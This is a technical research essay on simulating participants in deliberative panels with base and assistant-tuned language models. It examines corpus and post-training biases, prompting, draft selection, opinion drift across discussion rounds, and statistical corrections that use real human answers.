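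The History LLMs project trains models only on text from before cutoff years such as 1913. These models are attractive for simulating people of the time because they lack hindsight. A present-day model playing a diplomat in 1913 has been trained on text about the First World War, and its answers may reflect that. But old corpora consist mainly of what publishers printed and libraries preserved. Labourers, servants and colonized peoples appear in them largely as others described them, so the gap between text by a group and text about it is probably wider than on the web. These models are also of little use for simulating a modern mini-public, whose members may need to discuss topics that arose after the cutoff, such as nuclear power.

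### Choosing a voice with a prompt

Advocates of base models can reply that a skewed corpus need not produce a skewed simulation. In Kang and colleagues' mixture, the corpus determines the initial probability of each kind of speaker, and a prompt changes it. Researchers can prompt for farmers in proportion to their share of the population, even if few farmers write online. On this view, the corpus needs enough text from each group, but each group's share of the corpus doesn't matter much.

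For many groups that make up a small share of the corpus, a prompt that reliably picked out their writers would still give the model plenty of text to draw on. African American English, for example, made up only 0.07% of C4, but that is about 250,000 of its 365 million documents.

The difficulty lies in picking them out. Suppose that farmers wrote only 1 in 20 of the passages that present a farmer's voice, and that novelists, reporters and comedians wrote the rest. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a farmer is the author after the model reads a prompt are

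(1/19) × L,

where L is how many times likelier a farmer is than an outsider to write the words in the prompt. If L is 10, the chance of a real farmer's voice rises from 5% to 34%, and if L is 100 it rises to 84%. The label "a retired farmer from Ohio" does little, because outsiders use such labels at least as often as farmers do. A page written by an actual farmer, as in Leike's proposal, should do much better, since it will contain details that an outsider would seldom think of.

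A prompt cannot supply information that the corpus lacks. If a group wrote almost nothing, or if a filter removed most of what it wrote, the model has to extrapolate from writers who seem similar. This can happen even with a group that writes a great deal, because it may rarely write about the topic being deliberated. Farmers may post thousands of messages about soil and milk prices and hardly ever mention nuclear reactors. A model simulating a farmer will still produce an opinion about reactors, which it may have learned from journalists and activists.

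## Steering a base model and checking its output

A prompt can reliably produce a farmer's voice without making the simulated farmer deliberate. A researcher can tell an assistant-tuned model to consider the other side's reasons before it answers. A base model only continues documents, so given the same instruction, it may write another instruction or somebody's reply. To get reflection from a base model, the researcher has to write a document in which reflection would naturally come next.

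### One request in two forms

Suppose a researcher wants the retired farmer from Ohio to weigh the case for a reactor that he has opposed. The prompt for an assistant-tuned model could be an instruction:

> You are a retired farmer from Ohio on a citizens' panel about a new nuclear reactor. On the first day you spoke against it. Write down the best argument you have heard for the reactor and say what you think of it. Reply only with the farmer's words.

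For a base model, the researcher could write the top of a record that the panel's organizers might have kept:

> Citizens' panel on the reactor: written statements, day 3. Before the vote, each member wrote down the best reason they had heard from the other side and what they made of it. Member 14, a retired farmer from Ohio, spoke against the reactor on day 1. His statement, in full, reads

The second prompt contains no request and stops where the statement should begin, so a statement is the most likely continuation. Kang and colleagues prompted their base models on the same principle. They supplied the conversation so far, ended it with the next speaker's label, and cut off the output where another speaker's turn began.

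The kind of document the researcher chooses also affects what the model writes. Organizers who publish members' statements probably prefer thoughtful ones, so a model that has learned from such records may write a more thoughtful farmer than the one on the panel. A thread of complaints would probably produce an angrier farmer. The record also implies that he wrote something, whereas a real member might have handed in a blank page. This is a form of corpus leakage, and it is hard to avoid because every text belongs to some genre. The effect can be large. In an experiment that Andreas describes, naming a careful professor as the author made answers much more truthful. A sensible precaution is to run the same panel with several kinds of document and report how much the outcome changes.

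### How base models go wrong

Base models sometimes stop writing as the person they are simulating. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had base models of 24 to 70 billion parameters answer long interviews about a person's life. Some answers ran on into web-page code or a credit for a hurdy-gurdy recording. In others, the model wrote the interviewer's next questions and answered those too. The simulated speakers could also contradict themselves, for example by saying they grew up in California and later that they had always lived in another state.

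In the survey experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, 75% to 90% of the base models' answers were usable, depending on the model and the group it was simulating. All three models gave usable answers slightly more often when simulating very liberal people than very conservative ones, by 1 to 4 percentage points, so discarding unusable answers removes a slightly larger share of the very conservative responses.

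Such rates are tolerable in a survey but not in a discussion. The Korean simulations had six speakers and three rounds, or 18 turns. If each turn has an 85% chance of being usable, and failures are independent, only about 5% of discussions will have 18 usable turns.

Base models may also lose track of what a speaker wants over a long conversation. Kang and colleagues describe this as a known weakness, but their experiments don't measure it because the models wrote only single turns in otherwise real conversations.

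Prompt format also affects the output. The base version of Qwen3-14B matched public opinion better in free text than when it had to pick an answer letter. For the letter test, Grief-Albert and colleagues chose the wording that put the most probability on valid letters, without looking at which wording best matched the human answers. Choosing a prompt without regard to the answers it produces is important in simulated deliberation, where there is often no human answer to compare with. A researcher who tries ten documents and keeps the one with the most plausible outcome has partly chosen the outcome. But format does not seem to explain the base models' overall advantage, since Binz and colleagues found it under several prompt formats.

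### Why the output is hard to check

Two runs of the same prompt can produce quite different farmers, so a single transcript shows little. Even if 100 simulated panels split evenly for and against a reactor, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

Someone also has to interpret the free text. Grief-Albert and colleagues instructed their judge, a language model, to take answers at face value and not to infer a more socially desirable view than the one stated. They compared its labels with a team member's on 200 answers and got a Cohen's κ of 0.66, where 0 means that two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. The judges agreed on 81% of the 146 answers that both put into a category. These figures imply that only one judge thought the answer usable in roughly 24 of the other 54 cases, so much of the disagreement with base models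 is about what counts as an answer.

The judge is usually an assistant-tuned model, so its post-training can bias the results even if a base model wrote every answer. If the judge discards curt refusals as unusable or labels grudging concessions as agreement, the panel would look more cooperative than it was. Human labelers can catch these errors by checking a sample of answers, as long as it includes ones the judge discarded.

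More generally, judges have difficulty noticing when a simulator's answers lack variety. In a Turing test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), judges compared a model with a real person and took one GPT model for the human about 70% of the time. Kang and colleagues argue that this isn't evidence of a realistic simulation. If the two were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%, so the judges were telling them apart but applying the wrong labels. A judge who rates one answer at a time rewards whatever looks most typically human, so a simulator that always gave that answer would beat real people, who vary. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a classifier that compares a set of simulated answers with a set of real ones, which would reveal missing variety.

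Researchers can do without a judge by measuring the probability a model assigns to what a real person said next, as Binz and colleagues did for people's choices in experiments. This requires a record of what people said or chose, and access to the model's probabilities. It also tests one turn at a time, each following a real history, so it can't show whether a discussion the model generates itself becomes unrealistic by the eighteenth turn.

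### Long life stories

One way to keep a base model in character is to begin the document with a long account of the speaker's life. Suhong Moon and colleagues introduced a method for this, called Anthology, in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024). It has four steps:

1. A language model writes many life stories in response to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself".
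2. The researchers put demographic questions to the model with each story as context, which gives every story a probable age, sex, party and so on.
3. They select stories whose demographics together match the population they want to simulate.
4. The model answers the survey as a continuation of each selected story.

Kang, Moon and colleagues replaced the single request with an interview, using questions from the American Voices Project, which collects oral histories. Their stories averaged 2,500 tokens, and many reached 5,000, ten times the Anthology average. An assistant-tuned model checked each answer and rejected only those with factual contradictions or text that plainly didn't belong in the interview. The base model then generated a new answer to replace each rejected one. This process produced about 40,000 stories.

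They then tested whether a simulated Democrat answers as Democrats do or as outsiders imagine Democrats would. They used surveys in which partisans judge both parties, predict whether the other party's members would subvert democracy, and guess how those members see them. Real partisans tend to exaggerate the other side's hostility, and a model that reproduces only an outsider's view of partisans should get the size of these errors wrong. Compared with earlier methods, the long stories reduced the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers by 87% in the best case. The stories' length and consistency both contributed.

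The result is encouraging because it bears on the difference between text written by a group and text written about it. Other evidence on descriptions is less favourable. In experiments by Binz and colleagues, short facts about participants barely improved predictions, and the life stories that Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol did not reduce its error. Those stories were short and the model was assistant-tuned, and either difference could explain the contrast with the more encouraging result.

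Generated stories can bring corpus leakage back, because the model that writes them reflects the corpus's mixture of people who give long accounts of their own lives. Selecting among the stories can correct the share of women or Republicans, but not the share of people with traits that nobody measured. For example, the stories of rural conservatives over 65 might still over-represent the few who like writing about themselves. Even the correction for demographics is approximate, because a model estimates the labels.

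*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) matches each real participant in an experiment to the demographically closest story, which may not be a close match for an unusual participant. *Anamnesis* (2026) offers the method as an open-source platform that includes a database of stories, so a skew in the database could recur in every study that uses it. Leike's participants would write their own accounts, which avoids the problem but requires recruiting them.

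### Letting a tuned model choose among drafts

In Kang and colleagues' *tandem model*, a base model drafts several versions of the next remark, and an assistant-tuned model picks one, which it must copy word for word. In one variant, the tuned model first writes a plan covering what the speaker believes, wants and intends, then scores the drafts. In the other, it goes through the drafts in order and takes the first that meets every item on a checklist.

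The table shows results for drafts written by the base version of Mistral Small 24B, with Qwen3-14B as the selector. As before, a higher MAUVE score means a closer resemblance to human remarks, and a higher Vendi score means more variety.

| Collection | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, tandem | MAUVE, tuned Mistral | Vendi, base | Vendi, tandem | Vendi, tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
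| WildChat (AI chats) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| LMSYS (AI chats) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ (tourist enquiries) | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| DialOp (trip planning) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The tandem model kept most of the base model's resemblance to people and improved on it for tourist enquiries. On those enquiries, it also came closer than any other model tested to the human order of informing, requesting and thanking. The improvement depended on which model wrote the drafts. With drafts from Qwen3-14B's base version, MAUVE on tourist enquiries fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

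Variety fell in every collection, and in both collections of AI chats it ended below that of the tuned Mistral, though only slightly in LMSYS. Kang and colleagues describe the tandem model's diversity on Reddit as close to the base model's, but the loss was larger in three of the other four collections. Some of the lost variety was surely nonsense, which the selector is meant to remove. The scores can't show whether it also removed unusual but realistic people.

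There is a mathematical limit on how far selection can move a model. Let the selector rank all possible drafts from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The rank u of a random draft is spread evenly over that range, while the best of N drafts has the density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence between the two is

KL = ∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ · log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Researchers had commonly treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is an upper limit, and that the true value can be much lower when the model often repeats a draft. For N = 8, the limit is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural).

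A divergence within that limit is enough to reverse a panel's opinion. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives two outputs equally often and the selector always prefers one of them. The preferred output then appears with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, which is 99.6% for N = 8, at a divergence of 0.67 nats. More generally, if a view appears in a share p of the drafts, selection can raise that share to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight drafts, a view that the base model gives the farmer 10% of the time could appear 57% of the time. The limit applies to each turn separately, so the total divergence over 18 turns could reach about 22 nats.

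These are worst cases, and a selector that ignores opinions would leave the split unchanged. Kang and colleagues did not measure opinions or report the number of drafts. Selection can multiply the probability of any remark by at most N, so a tuned selector cannot add its own wording to what the farmer says. It also cannot supply an argument that the base model never drafts.

A result about preference training suggests what a good selector would do. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, start from the same objective as Korbak and colleagues and ask when optimizing a reward r turns a model π₀ into a copy of the human distribution p_H. It does so only if

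r(x, y) = β log[p_H(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x),

where β is the price of drift and c(x) depends only on the prompt. The reward must favour each response exactly as much as the model under-produces it. Now suppose that a base model writes as people do 85% of the time and otherwise writes text that no person would. The ratio inside the logarithm is then the same for every human response and zero for the rest. The right selector discards the nonsense and has no preference among the remaining drafts.

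The critic in the interview study comes close to this, because it rejected incoherent drafts without filtering for opinion. A selector that picks the best draft is further from it. Even a plain filter can change the mix of opinions if it rejects angry drafts as incoherent. If half the drafts are calm and half are angry, and the critic rejects 10% of the calm ones and 30% of the angry ones, 56% of the surviving drafts will be calm. Researchers could detect this by having people read a sample of the rejected drafts.

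Other uses of the selector carry more risk. Kang and colleagues suggest that it could screen out harmful content or enforce community standards. On a panel about whether a chatbot should tell a racist joke, one of Leike's example questions, this might remove some of the views the panel is meant to record. Kang and colleagues are also exploring a selector that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact and accepts drafts that mention it at that rate. This could stop the farmer from knowing too much reactor physics, but the tuned model's estimate of what farmers know would then shape his arguments.

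### Training on what people said and did

A more thorough remedy is to continue training the model on human behaviour. Joseph Suh and colleagues (2025) did this with survey data, reading the model's answers from its first-token probabilities. This trains a model to predict which answers a group chooses, but not how its members argue for them.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller collection of psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better by an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Instruction tuning made predictions worse by an average of 0.11. So further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like if the target is people's actual responses. But Centaur's strength is in laboratory tasks, and nobody has shown that it carries over to an argument about a reactor.

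Yuan and colleagues tried to make two small assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, answer more like the people who post on Reddit and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They compared three methods:

- prompting, either with a request for natural, concise answers or with a persona describing an ordinary user of the site;
- DPO, with a human response as the preferred answer and the model's own as the rejected one;
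- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the human responses, all weighted equally.

At first, a classifier could tell the assistants' answers from people's almost perfectly. SFT on human responses made the two harder to tell apart than the other methods did. It also brought the average length of answers and the variation among answers to the same question closer to human levels. These gains appeared even on questions from the site that were not in the model's training data. Persona prompts shortened the answers but recovered less of the variation, and DPO had small or inconsistent effects.

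In another experiment that bears directly on Leike's plan, they trained models on one pool of human responses, weighting the responses either equally or by readers' votes. Compared with equal weighting, favouring popular responses lowered the probability that the models gave to unseen human responses. Favouring unpopular responses also lowered it, as did shuffling the weights at random in all 40 runs. Training a simulator mainly on the most admired contributions to recorded deliberations would probably make it less faithful to the participants, even though real people wrote them all.

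These results suggest that a researcher without a base model could repair an assistant, but they do not show how complete the repair would be. The comparison included no base model, and it measured populations of single answers rather than individuals in conversation. Training also introduces the skews of a new and much smaller body of text. Stack Exchange posts come from a narrow group of authors, and recorded mini-publics include only people who agreed to take part. Liu and colleagues found that SFT can exaggerate the majority in its data, so a simulator trained on deliberators who lean one way might lean further that way than they did.

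### Which base models researchers can get

Most of these methods need a base model, but developers rarely release one for their best systems. Grief-Albert and colleagues noted in August 2026 that the base versions of frontier models were still unavailable, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the differences between base and tuned models persist at that scale. The matched pairs had 7 to 32 billion parameters in Grief-Albert's study and 7 to 24 billion in Kang's.

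Access to large base models is also getting worse. The latest Qwen generations have no base release as large as Qwen2.5-72B. That is probably why Qwen2.5-72B predicted people best in the study by Binz and colleagues, even though newer Qwen base models did better than older ones of similar size. The evidence about larger models is mixed. Post-training did more damage in newer Qwen generations, but on SimBench it tended to help large models and hurt small ones, at least when the tuned models stated percentages.

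A researcher in late 2026 has to choose between a modest open base model and a much more capable assistant, not between two versions of the same frontier model. The assistant may give the farmer better arguments and follow the debate more closely, while the base model may give a more realistic range of farmers. A tandem model could pair an open base model with a frontier assistant as its selector, but the farmer could still make only the arguments that the smaller model can draft. A developer could avoid that limit by running simulated mini-publics on its own unreleased base model, but outside researchers could not then repeat the simulation or compare the base model with the assistant made from it.

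## How each kind of leakage distorts an estimate of values

Base models and assistant-tuned models make different errors when simulating people. How easy an error is to repair depends largely on whether the simulation includes the wrong mix of people or misrepresents how they would answer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population supports a policy. A simulation's estimate is a weighted average over groups,

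estimate = Σ w(g) · a(g),

where w(g) is the weight of group g in the simulation and a(g) is the share of its simulated members who support the policy. If W(g) and A(g) are the true values, the error is

Σ [w(g) − W(g)] · A(g) + Σ w(g) · [a(g) − A(g)].

The first sum comes from wrong weights and the second from wrong answers within groups. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, use a similar split for simulated consumers and call the two parts "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT". Kang and colleagues' mixture equation has the same two parts.

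### One policy and three errors

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A population is 60% rural and 40% urban, and 30% of rural people and 80% of urban people support the policy. True support is therefore 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50%. The table shows three ways a simulation could get this wrong.

| | Rural support | Urban support | Urban weight | Estimate | Estimate with census weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
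| Truth | 30% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Too many urban voices | 30% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Tuning pulls everyone towards 90% | 60% | 85% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Model misdescribes rural people | 50% | 80% | 40% | 62% | 62% |

Urban voices could be overrepresented because city dwellers wrote most of the corpus. Post-stratification, a standard survey method, corrects this. The paper *balance* (2023), on a software package for weighting samples, describes the method as giving each group the share it has in the population. In this example, that restores the correct 50%.

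Post-stratification does not correct the pull towards 90%. Assistant training has moved both groups halfway there, to 60% and 85%, and any weighted average of those figures is at least 60%. When the model misdescribes rural people, reweighting could produce 50% only by leaving out urban people, which would give the right number without correcting the error about rural people.

A researcher who saw only the two estimates of 70% could not tell which one census weights would repair.

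Most simulated deliberations already use personas in census proportions, so their remaining errors are mainly within groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares European survey respondents with simulated versions of them and finds that weighting does little to correct such errors. The respondents' recorded characteristics explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, so the simulations greatly overstated how well these characteristics predict opinion. Applying survey weights changed the figures only to 18%, 69% and 73%.

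### When corpus leakage is a weighting error

Corpus leakage can be a problem of weights or of answers, depending on how finely the researcher divides the population. Suppose that a quarter of rural people post online often and 60% of them support the policy, while only 20% of the rest do, so true rural support is 30%. If three quarters of the rural text comes from the frequent posters, the simulated figure is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50%, as in the last row of the table. The simulated answer for rural people is wrong because frequent posters have too much weight within the rural group.

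*Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) states that post-stratification treats the people sampled from each group as a simple random sample of that group. That assumption fails here. Dividing rural people by how often they post would repair the estimate, but a census doesn't record that, and the model would also have to respond correctly to a prompt describing someone who never posts. If outsiders wrote most of the text about rural people, no finer division would help, because the corpus would contain too little text by rural people to reweight.

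Post-training leakage more often distorts the answers. In Korbak and colleagues' formula, the reward makes favoured answers more likely after any prompt, including one that describes a farmer. Tuning can also distort how much weight each group gets if a model asked for "a resident" nearly always produces the same sort of resident, but naming the groups in the prompt should mostly correct that.

Tuned models can also exaggerate the differences between groups, as those tested by Grief-Albert and colleagues did. If a simulation put rural support at 10% and urban support at 100%, its total of 46% would be only four points off, although its estimate for each group would be off by 20 points.

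The two errors can also occur together. With too many urban voices and the pull towards 90%, the estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 85 = 80%. Census weights then lower it by only 10 points, to 70%, compared with 20 points without the pull. Tuning has halved the difference between the groups, so their proportions affect the estimate half as much.

### What rounds of discussion add

In a simulated deliberation, a small pull can act again in every round. Suppose each round moves opinion 20% of the remaining distance towards 90%. If support starts at x₀, after t rounds it is

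x(t) = 90 − (90 − x₀) · 0.8ᵗ.

Support rises from 50% to 58%, then 64%, then about 70% over three rounds. Rural support reaches 59% and urban support 85%, almost the same as in the table's row for tuning. A tendency too weak to notice in one answer can therefore have a large effect on the outcome.

The starting mix of people matters less as the discussion goes on. A panel with too many urban voices starts at 70% instead of 50%. This 20-point difference shrinks to 10 points after three rounds and to about 2 after ten. Both panels are then close to 90%, so choosing the participants carefully has achieved very little.

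The best evidence for such a pull comes from Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They had pairs of agents argue for five rounds about 12 statements, from abortion to pizza, using six models, none of them a base model. Their equation for the change in an agent's opinion includes the term

β · e^(−t/τ) · (b − x),

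where x is the agent's opinion, b is the model's point of attraction on that topic, β is the strength of the pull and τ sets how quickly it fades. Other terms cover the influence of the other speaker, a habit of agreeing with any statement, and the effect of who spoke first.

In all six models, the pull towards b explained more of the opinion changes than any other single term. The point b was usually close to the answer the model gave when it had no assigned opinion. But with GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, whose agents changed their opinions least, the other speaker's influence tended to have the larger estimated effect.

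The pull also faded within a few rounds, which the simple formula leaves out. If it started at 20% and halved each round, support in the example would never pass about 64%. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) also reports that most opinion change happens in the first three rounds. Extending a simulated discussion may therefore do less harm than the formula predicts, but it won't undo the early drift.

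Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted several equations to the electric-car discussions of six assistants. A shared attractor, a point toward which everyone's opinion moves, gave the best fit only for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The discussions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fitted a rule in which speakers average the opinions they hear but stay partly attached to their own first opinion. If everyone hears everyone and is equally attached, this rule reduces disagreement without changing the group's average. Participants can therefore converge while the estimate stays at 50%, so researchers should check whether the average moves as well as whether participants agree.

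### A base model's own point of attraction

Base models may also have points of attraction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 steps, with a model rephrasing, continuing or taking inspiration from the previous text at each step. They then fitted a line relating the final text to the first one,

final = I + s · initial,

for properties such as length and toxicity. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach the value I/(1 − s), and 1 − s measures the strength of the attraction. For three rounds of the policy discussion, s is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and I is about 44, which gives back the point of attraction at 90% and a strength of 0.49.

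The base versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B also had points of attraction. Tuning moved these points towards shorter and more difficult texts but hardly changed them for toxicity or positivity. It also made the pull towards them stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. A base model's discussions might likewise drift towards a position that is common in its corpus, though this experiment measured properties of texts, not opinions.

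The same method would work for opinions. A researcher could start simulated panels with 20%, 50% and 80% support, fit a line to the results, and compare the attraction in a base model with that in the assistant made from it. Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction when models continued a text freely than when they rephrased it. Deliberation also gives a model a lot of freedom, so attraction may be strong there too.

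Drift alone doesn't prove leakage, because people's opinions change too. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which reviews polls taken before and after organized deliberation, notes that substantial changes in average opinion are not uncommon. If real support for the policy rose from 50% to 65%, a simulated rise to 70% would be off by 5 points, not 20. Only data from people can show whether drift is leakage or a realistic change of opinion.

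### Correction with real answers

If a researcher knew the pull exactly, undoing it would be easy. With a pull of strength p towards 90%, the true value is

A = (a − 90p) / (1 − p).

For the halfway pull, this is (70 − 45) / 0.5 = 50%. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles any sampling error in the simulated figure, so 2 points become 4. With a pull of 90%, 2 points would become 20, because the simulation would contain so little information about the original opinions.

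In practice nobody knows the pull, and researchers have to measure the error by asking people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain a method called prediction-powered inference. The researcher interviews n people, simulates those same people, and simulates a much larger number N of others. The corrected estimate is

Ȳ − λ(f̄ₙ − f̄_N),

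where Ȳ is the average real answer, f̄ₙ is the average simulated answer for the people interviewed, and f̄_N is the average for the others. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, with λ = 0 ignoring the simulation.

Suppose 51% of 200 people interviewed support the policy. The model predicts 71% support among them and 70% among 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 51 − (71 − 70) = 50%. The model overestimates support by 20 points, but that error appears in both simulated averages and cancels. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the people interviewed were slightly more favourable than the population. The method works the same way whether the error came from the corpus or from post-training.

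The correction needs simulated people who come from the same population as the interviewees, or are reweighted to match it, and a model that hasn't trained on the interviewees' answers. The people who agree to an interview also must not differ from the rest in ways the researcher can't adjust for. When Tigre and Souto tested a related correction on artificial data in which people's willingness to answer depended on their answer, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of cases. A mini-public that attracts only people who like discussing politics could have this problem.

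*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that such a correction can bring bias within 5% with as few as 100 human answers. The gain in precision is usually small, though. In one study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. When simulated answers far outnumber real ones, the best λ multiplies the effective sample size for estimating an average by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their simulated answers. A gain of 13% corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.34.

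With a good human sample, a pull that shifts everyone's estimated views but keeps people in the same order lowers ρ only a little, and the sample removes the bias it causes. Mixing up who holds which views also lowers ρ, and no choice of λ can recover the lost information. The more useful model is therefore the one that better distinguishes one person from another, even if its average is further off.

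Correcting only the total can also make the estimates for individual groups less accurate. When the model misdescribes rural people in the example, the overall estimate is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from everyone gives the correct total of 50%, but lowers the estimate of urban support from a correct 80% to 68%. Tigre and Souto cite a case from Krsteski and colleagues in which a population-level correction increased the error for women by 58.5%. Correcting each group separately avoids this problem, but requires enough interviews in each group.

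### Views that nobody has held

Value elicitation often aims at what people would think after reflection. When that reflection is a few days of organized study, researchers can still correct the estimate by asking the participants again afterwards. But they need individual answers to match with the simulated ones, and these are missing for the South Korean reactor panel's later surveys.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) shows how to use a simulation's errors on earlier questions when there are no human answers to the current one. Suppose a simulation predicts 70% support after deliberation, and researchers have also simulated nine past deliberations whose real outcomes they know. If the largest error was 25 points, an interval from 45% to 95% should contain the real outcome with at least 90% probability, ignoring sampling error. This claim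 requires at least nine past cases.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning roughly that the new case could have come anywhere in the sequence of old ones. A tenth deliberation on local energy policy might qualify if the first nine concerned similar policies. Tan and Zrnic also show how the guarantee weakens as the new case becomes less like the old ones.

Neither method works for the views Yudkowsky had in mind. Prediction-powered inference needs real answers, and nobody has yet held these views. There are also no past cases in which researchers simulated such views and then learned the truth. The nearest substitute is a model's error in simulating people who have deliberated for three days, but it is unclear why that should resemble its error in simulating people who have thought for a thousand years. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes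 the general point that such corrections are valid only if they are based on human responses.

### Errors that models share

Where human data are missing, a researcher can still compare models to find errors that differ between developers. If post-training pulled three assistants halfway towards 90%, 70% and 40%, their estimates in the example would be 70%, 60% and 45%. The disagreement would be a warning, and the average of 58% would be closer to the truth than the worst estimate. But if three base models had all learned the same outsiders' picture of rural people, each would give 62%, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

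Averaging m models whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r leaves an error variance of

σ² · (r + (1 − r)/m).

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging three models reduces the typical error by 42%. If r = 0.78, averaging three reduces it by only 8%, and averaging any number of models reduces it by at most 12%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how much bias the models share, because forecasters who all correctly give an event a 50% chance will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, whatever happens. Opinion surveys would be a better test because the target is a known percentage, not a single unpredictable event.

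Corpus errors can differ between developers, and post-training errors can be shared. Still, developers draw on much of the same web, so some corpus errors are likely to be common to all their models. Differences between the assistants in the electric-car discussions suggest that other dispositions vary by model, and the models' ranking by how much disagreement remained was similar when the topic changed to a four-day working week.

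But developers also use similar post-training data, and some train new assistants on the answers of older ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes on knowledge and reasoning tests, and that this trend is steeper among tuned models than among base models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors in models from the same developer, but also in more accurate models generally. Neither paper measured opinions, but both suggest that three leading assistants could share a bias toward compromise.

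Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it can reveal a disposition that post-training gave to every assistant. Comparing base models trained on different corpora can reveal some of the errors that come from the corpora. Neither comparison would reveal an error common to every available corpus, and finding one would require asking the people the models simulate.
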